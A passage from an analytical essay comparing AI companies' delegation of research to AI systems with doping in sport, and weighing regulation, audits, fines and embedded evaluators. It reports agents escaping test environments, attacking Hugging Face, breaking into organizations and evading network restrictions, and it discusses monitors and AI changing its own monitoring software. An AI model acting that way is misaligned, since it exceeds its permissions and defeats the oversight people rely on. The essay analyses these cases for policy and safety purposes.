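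Two other results have no close counterpart in doping. First, firms can also wait too long. If tests are poor and the products are alike, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens. Second, a firm with no competitors can release too early if others bear part of the damage, whereas an athlete with no rivals has little reason to take EPO. By the model's formula, if a safe product is worth 100 to the firm and another 50 to its customers, a monopolist is too eager to release whenever it pays for less than two-thirds of the damage.

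### Where the comparison with doping holds

| | Cyclist taking EPO | AI company delegating its research |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the rider | Mostly other people, except in a catastrophe |
| How certain the harm is | Known danger, uncertain size | Some incidents, but the feared catastrophe has not happened |
| What the gain consists of | Beating or keeping up with others | A lead over others, and also more work done |
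| Whether rivals can see it | Hidden | Companies announce the delegation, but outsiders see little of the checking |
| How many compete | A whole field | A handful at the top |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is the closest match in the AI literature to the doping model. It describes how, when one company cuts safety testing, others feel pressure to do the same. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but investing less in safety than they would like.

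The biggest difference is who gets hurt. It is much less puzzling that informed managers risk other people's safety than that informed athletes damage their own bodies. In this respect an AI company is more like the East German sports officials than like Andreu or Zabriskie. Only a disaster on the scale Amodei fears would put executives in the athletes' position, and then their rivals' recklessness would hurt them as much as their own would.

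Whether competition improves safety also depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest heavily in safety, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. Customers soon notice if an AI system deletes files, but not if it carries a small chance of catastrophe, and the paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

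Athletes hide doping, whereas AI companies advertise how much work they delegate. The companies mostly keep private how powerful their unreleased models are and how well they monitor them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls the public evidence on automated AI research "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR had far better access in October, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Competition therefore keeps rivals from sharing some of the information they would need to trust each other.

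Publishing more is not always safer, however. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can have opposite effects. Companies that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut corners to win. A report that a rival's AI now leads a quarter of its research could have either effect. A company in an assurance game needs to know whether its rival is being careful, and it cannot learn that from how much work the rival delegates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how automation affects oversight as well as how extensive it is.

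The leading AI companies are close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare answers from two AI models, and in March Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other. Under the standard chess rating formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. A small gain in speed could change the order, and in Berentsen's model an advantage is worth most in a close contest. Having few competitors should help, because danger rises with the number of firms in the Chicago model, and four companies can watch each other more easily than 150 cyclists can.

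### Whether there is anything to win

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line and knowledge spreads, so a leader who speeds up often helps competitors advance too. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their case applies to companies. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI later overtook Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one four months later. Customers can also switch easily from one model to another.

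In Choi and colleagues' model, this means that a firm that releases early alone keeps little more than half of the market. If it keeps exactly half in the example, it gets 20 by releasing early and 40 by waiting, so no firm releases early. Arbel and Tokson would then be right that firms give up little by holding back. Choi and colleagues think the advantage of releasing early is real, because users supply data that improves a model, people dislike switching once a system has learned their habits, and a company with better AI can use it to build its next system faster.

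Arbel and Tokson accept that the last of these could give a lasting lead if it compounded, but they doubt it will. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research weakens their argument but doesn't settle the question, since a company can speed up for a while and still run short of chips or electricity.

The lack of a finish line matters less. Professional cycling has none either, because there is always another season, and riders doped to keep their places from one year to the next. People can also chase a prize that isn't real. Arbel and Tokson themselves call the race a belief that may be self-fulfilling. They worry that governments that hold this belief will give AI agents too much authority, and they point to drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

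However, if organizations race to delegate work to AI mostly because they believe it gives them an advantage, evidence that the advantage is small could slow them more than warnings about the danger, just as proof that a drug doesn't work would deter athletes more than warnings about its risks.

### Delegation that would pay anyway

Another objection is that companies delegate to AI because it is useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume overstates the benefit, but even a company with no rivals would want a fraction of that gain.

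Delegating to AI differs from doping, where one rider's gain is mostly another's loss. If AI helps every company produce better software or medicines, society can be better off when they all delegate, and more delegation is then no sign of a race to the bottom. Delegation resembles EPO use only to the extent that a company gains speed by dropping checks it would have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. Anthropic's 26% does not measure how much speed comes from dropping those checks, which would be none if people supervised the work as well as they did before. Anthropic's figures for blocked actions are not enough to tell whether they did, because they count only what the monitor caught.

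The same distinction applies to ordinary businesses. Two accounting firms might use AI to prepare tax returns and employ people to check them. Dropping the human check would save each firm 30 but add 10 in expected claims from clients. A firm that drops it alone gains 20, and more if it cuts its prices and wins clients. If both drop it, competition may push their prices down by the full 30, leaving each firm 10 worse off than before.

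The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma, but their clients have gained 30 each time. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on the damage that the claims don't cover. Clients are better off without the human check if unnoticed errors cost them 5, and worse off if the errors cost them 50. Unlike a cyclist with thick blood, clients may be getting something for the risk they bear, but they can judge whether the gain is worth the risk only if they know that nobody is checking their returns.

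## Which anti-doping remedies could work for AI delegation

Two accounting firms that wanted to keep having people check their clients' tax returns would need a rule that applied to both, and each would need a way to know that the other obeyed it. Sport built such rules for doping over several decades. Governments and AI companies started later, and by December 2026 four of their arrangements resembled parts of the anti-doping system.

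The European Union's AI Act carries the largest penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois will require outside audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

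On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will control what its models can do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on the deadlines listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

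Anthropic has also let an outside team work inside the company since October.

| | Who must comply | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission has asked companies for information |
| Illinois law | Large developers with users in the state | An auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits start in 2028 |
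| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An auditor each company hires | None | Auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | Six METR employees | None | Under way |

### A list of prohibited practices

An athlete and his rivals can look up whether a drug is on WADA's list. The EU has a public list of prohibited uses of AI, which since 2 December has included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But outsiders can find and report such a product, whereas delegation happens inside a company. None of the four arrangements has a common list of prohibited uses of AI within a company's own work.

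The US government has written rules for its reviews of the most advanced models but kept them private, Nolan reported in August (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. The secrecy is also a problem for companies that would hold back if their rivals did, because they can't see what the rules require of those rivals.

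Illinois requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. The rules must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight, which is the main danger of delegation. This is a bit like letting each cycling team write its own prohibited list, because a company that promises more exposes itself to more penalties than one that promises little. A company may also loosen its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

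TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The objection is reasonable, but a short common list of prohibited practices would largely answer it. The list could forbid companies from letting an AI system change the software that monitors it, or from running agents with internet access when nobody is in a position to stop them. An auditor could check both without judging whether a company is safe overall. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. These standards would come close to a prohibited list if all six adopted the same ones and published them, but the companies have not yet promised to do either.

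### Testers inside the company, and who chooses them

Doping officers can visit an athlete's home without warning. AI evaluators wouldn't need surprise visits if they worked inside the company they evaluate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

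It is unclear how narrow the redactions will be, given how much Anthropic cut from METR's assessment of its research. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The volume of transcripts supports his objection. If the six only read the transcripts that Anthropic's screening software flags, each would have nearly 17,000 to read a week.

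They could draw a random sample instead. If METR checked 300 randomly chosen pieces of AI work and found that people had properly reviewed all of them, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pieces had not been properly reviewed. Sampling can therefore show whether a company usually checks its AI's work, which is what rivals most need to know, but it would almost certainly miss a single harmful act among a billion decisions.

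The tester also needs to be free to find problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a criterion that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. According to Reuters, experts have raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their evaluators.

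Illinois could fix this fairly easily, because it already charges large developers for the cost of running the law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Amodei wants the federal government to go further. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he has called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that can block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can keep an aircraft from flying.

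The European Commission comes closest to a tester with no incentive to overlook violations, because it does not depend on AI companies for business. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can demand documents and, if they are not enough, conduct its own evaluation of a model. It sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. A request for documents still gives a company time to prepare, so the Commission does not yet have anything like an unannounced doping test.

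### Records that someone can check later

AI companies should be easier to check after the fact than the Olympians whose stored samples laboratories retested. Computers can record every action an AI agent takes, and a better monitor could check those records years later. Unlike athletes, companies don't retire, so a late penalty should deter them more, though the managers responsible may have left by then.

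The Illinois law does little to make this possible because it leaves the evidence with the developer, much like letting a cyclist store his own blood samples. A developer must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but the section on audits does not require it to keep the agents' logs. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy or remove material, and the state normally receives only a redacted report.

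A law could require companies to keep the logs and send a regulator a digital fingerprint of them each week. This is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The code would reveal no trade secrets, but an auditor in 2031 could use it to confirm that the logs from 2028 had not changed since the company sent it. It would not help if the company had never recorded the activity, or if somebody had falsified the logs before the code was computed.

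Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. If an agent broke into another company without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses that would warn regulators about careless delegation could therefore go unreported.

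### Fines compared with the gain

The expected-sanction calculation for doping also applies to companies. A hypothetical company with annual sales of €50 billion could release its next model a month earlier if people stopped reviewing the code its AI writes. The extra month would be worth €500 million in profit, and officials would have a one-in-ten chance of finding out. For simplicity, this example treats a dollar as worth a euro.

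| Penalty | Size | Expected penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | €1 million | €0.1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, maximum fine | €1.5 billion | €150 million | 33% |
| EU, model off the market for a year | €6.25 billion | €625 million | 8% |

The last row assumes that Europeans buy a quarter of the company's output and that half of each sale is profit.

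The Illinois fine is so small that, even if the state caught every violation, it would have to prove more than 160 of them to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine is large, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection it deters only violations that gain less than 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's sales. Losing the European market would be enough to deter the company in this example. But European customers would lose the product too, so a company might doubt that officials would impose that penalty.

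The €500 million is the weakest assumption. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead in AI soon disappears, the month might be worth €100 million, and the EU fine would then be enough. A company that would keep its reviews if its rivals kept theirs needs no fine, as long as it trusts them to do so. The published Illinois audits could help build that trust, even though the penalties are tiny.

The Commission has also not settled when the fines apply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January over agents that broke out of their test environments. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

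Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a company that carelessly handed its research to an unreleased model would risk a fine only if the model escaped, as if a sport punished a rider for taking EPO only if he had a blood clot.

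### Making executives pay

Managers in Wu and Bayer's experiment were less eager to cheat when they shared the fine. The case for trying shared fines is stronger in AI companies, where managers decide how much to delegate and shareholders bear most of any fine on the company.

None of the four arrangements does so. The accord puts a board committee at each company in charge of oversight, but the companies say only that they "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January. In Illinois, auditors must assess whether the company has put senior people in charge of its controls and given them real power, but the penalties fall on the company. An executive who lost a year's bonus after a bad audit would probably care more than a company that paid $1 million.

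However, personal penalties could also make executives avoid learning about problems, like the French-speaking rider who tried hard not to look at what he was taking, and give them more reason to mislead auditors. Illinois offers a partial answer by protecting employees who report dangers. Developers may not retaliate against staff who work on these risks and warn the state about them, and large developers must set up an anonymous channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained. Reporting that nobody reviews the AI's work is easier for an engineer than reporting doping is for a cyclist, who usually has to admit that he doped too.

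### When one company stops and its rivals don't

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for the rest of the industry. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

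OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got around the company's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

Both companies stopped after their own models had caused trouble. A company that ignores general warnings may stop after an incident of its own, because it has to deal with investigators, angry customers and repairs, and it can avoid the next incident by stopping. The first pauses were also short and partial, so the companies lost little. OpenAI began releasing its new model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

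It is hard to tell whether rivals followed OpenAI in pausing. Anthropic paused at about the same time, but its own incidents are enough to explain that. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns but implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. These launches are only weak evidence that rivals ignored the pauses, since companies plan releases well in advance and outsiders can't see how fast they are training the next model.

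The pauses also did not stop delegation. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, the month in which the company reported its own pause.

Rivals did follow each other in accepting outside checks. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and by the end of the month six companies had signed up to external audits. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Still, an evaluator slows a company much less than a pause does, so companies can go first more easily. OpenAI set no end date for its September pause. If OpenAI loses its position because of the pause, other companies will be less willing to stop on their own.

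### What does not carry over from sport

An evaluator can test how well people check an AI's work by planting harmful changes in it and counting how many the reviewers stop. Company records are not enough, because they can show that a person approved the work but not that they read it. If reviewers caught nine out of ten planted changes last year and five out of ten this year, oversight has become weaker, whatever the company's policy says. In one respect this is better than a doping test, because it measures the checking directly, while a doping test looks for traces of doping. The evaluators would need to keep reviewers from learning which changes were planted, and remove any planted changes the reviewers missed.

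AI also has no equivalent of WADA, whose single code applies worldwide. But a sport's rules bind athletes mainly because they want to enter its competitions, and a state's AI law can bind developers in the same way because they want customers there. The Illinois law applies to any large developer with users in the state. WTOP News reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York, which have similar laws, make up about 40% of the American AI market. The federal government could still undo these laws. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule is at least roughly as strict and also requires independent audits.

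Careless delegation mostly harms outsiders, which makes warnings less effective but strengthens the case for enforcement. Philosophers disagree about whether a sport may stop informed adults from risking their own health, but a company can be stopped from endangering strangers without settling that question. Strangers can also sue, which gives companies a reason to avoid harming them. The Illinois law gives them no new right to sue, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

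Governments are the hardest problem because they compete too. In East Germany and Russia, the state helped athletes dope instead of stopping them. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February. Its stated purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A government with that aim may not want to find that its leading companies are careless.

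The best reply is that foreign regulators can examine a company that its own government favors. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's requests for information in August also went to Chinese companies. Governments also have their own reasons to want checks, since an escaped agent may attack computers in their own countries. But this reply is weaker than the others, because the Commission can act only on models that reach the European market, and the AI Act exempts military systems, where governments compete most directly.
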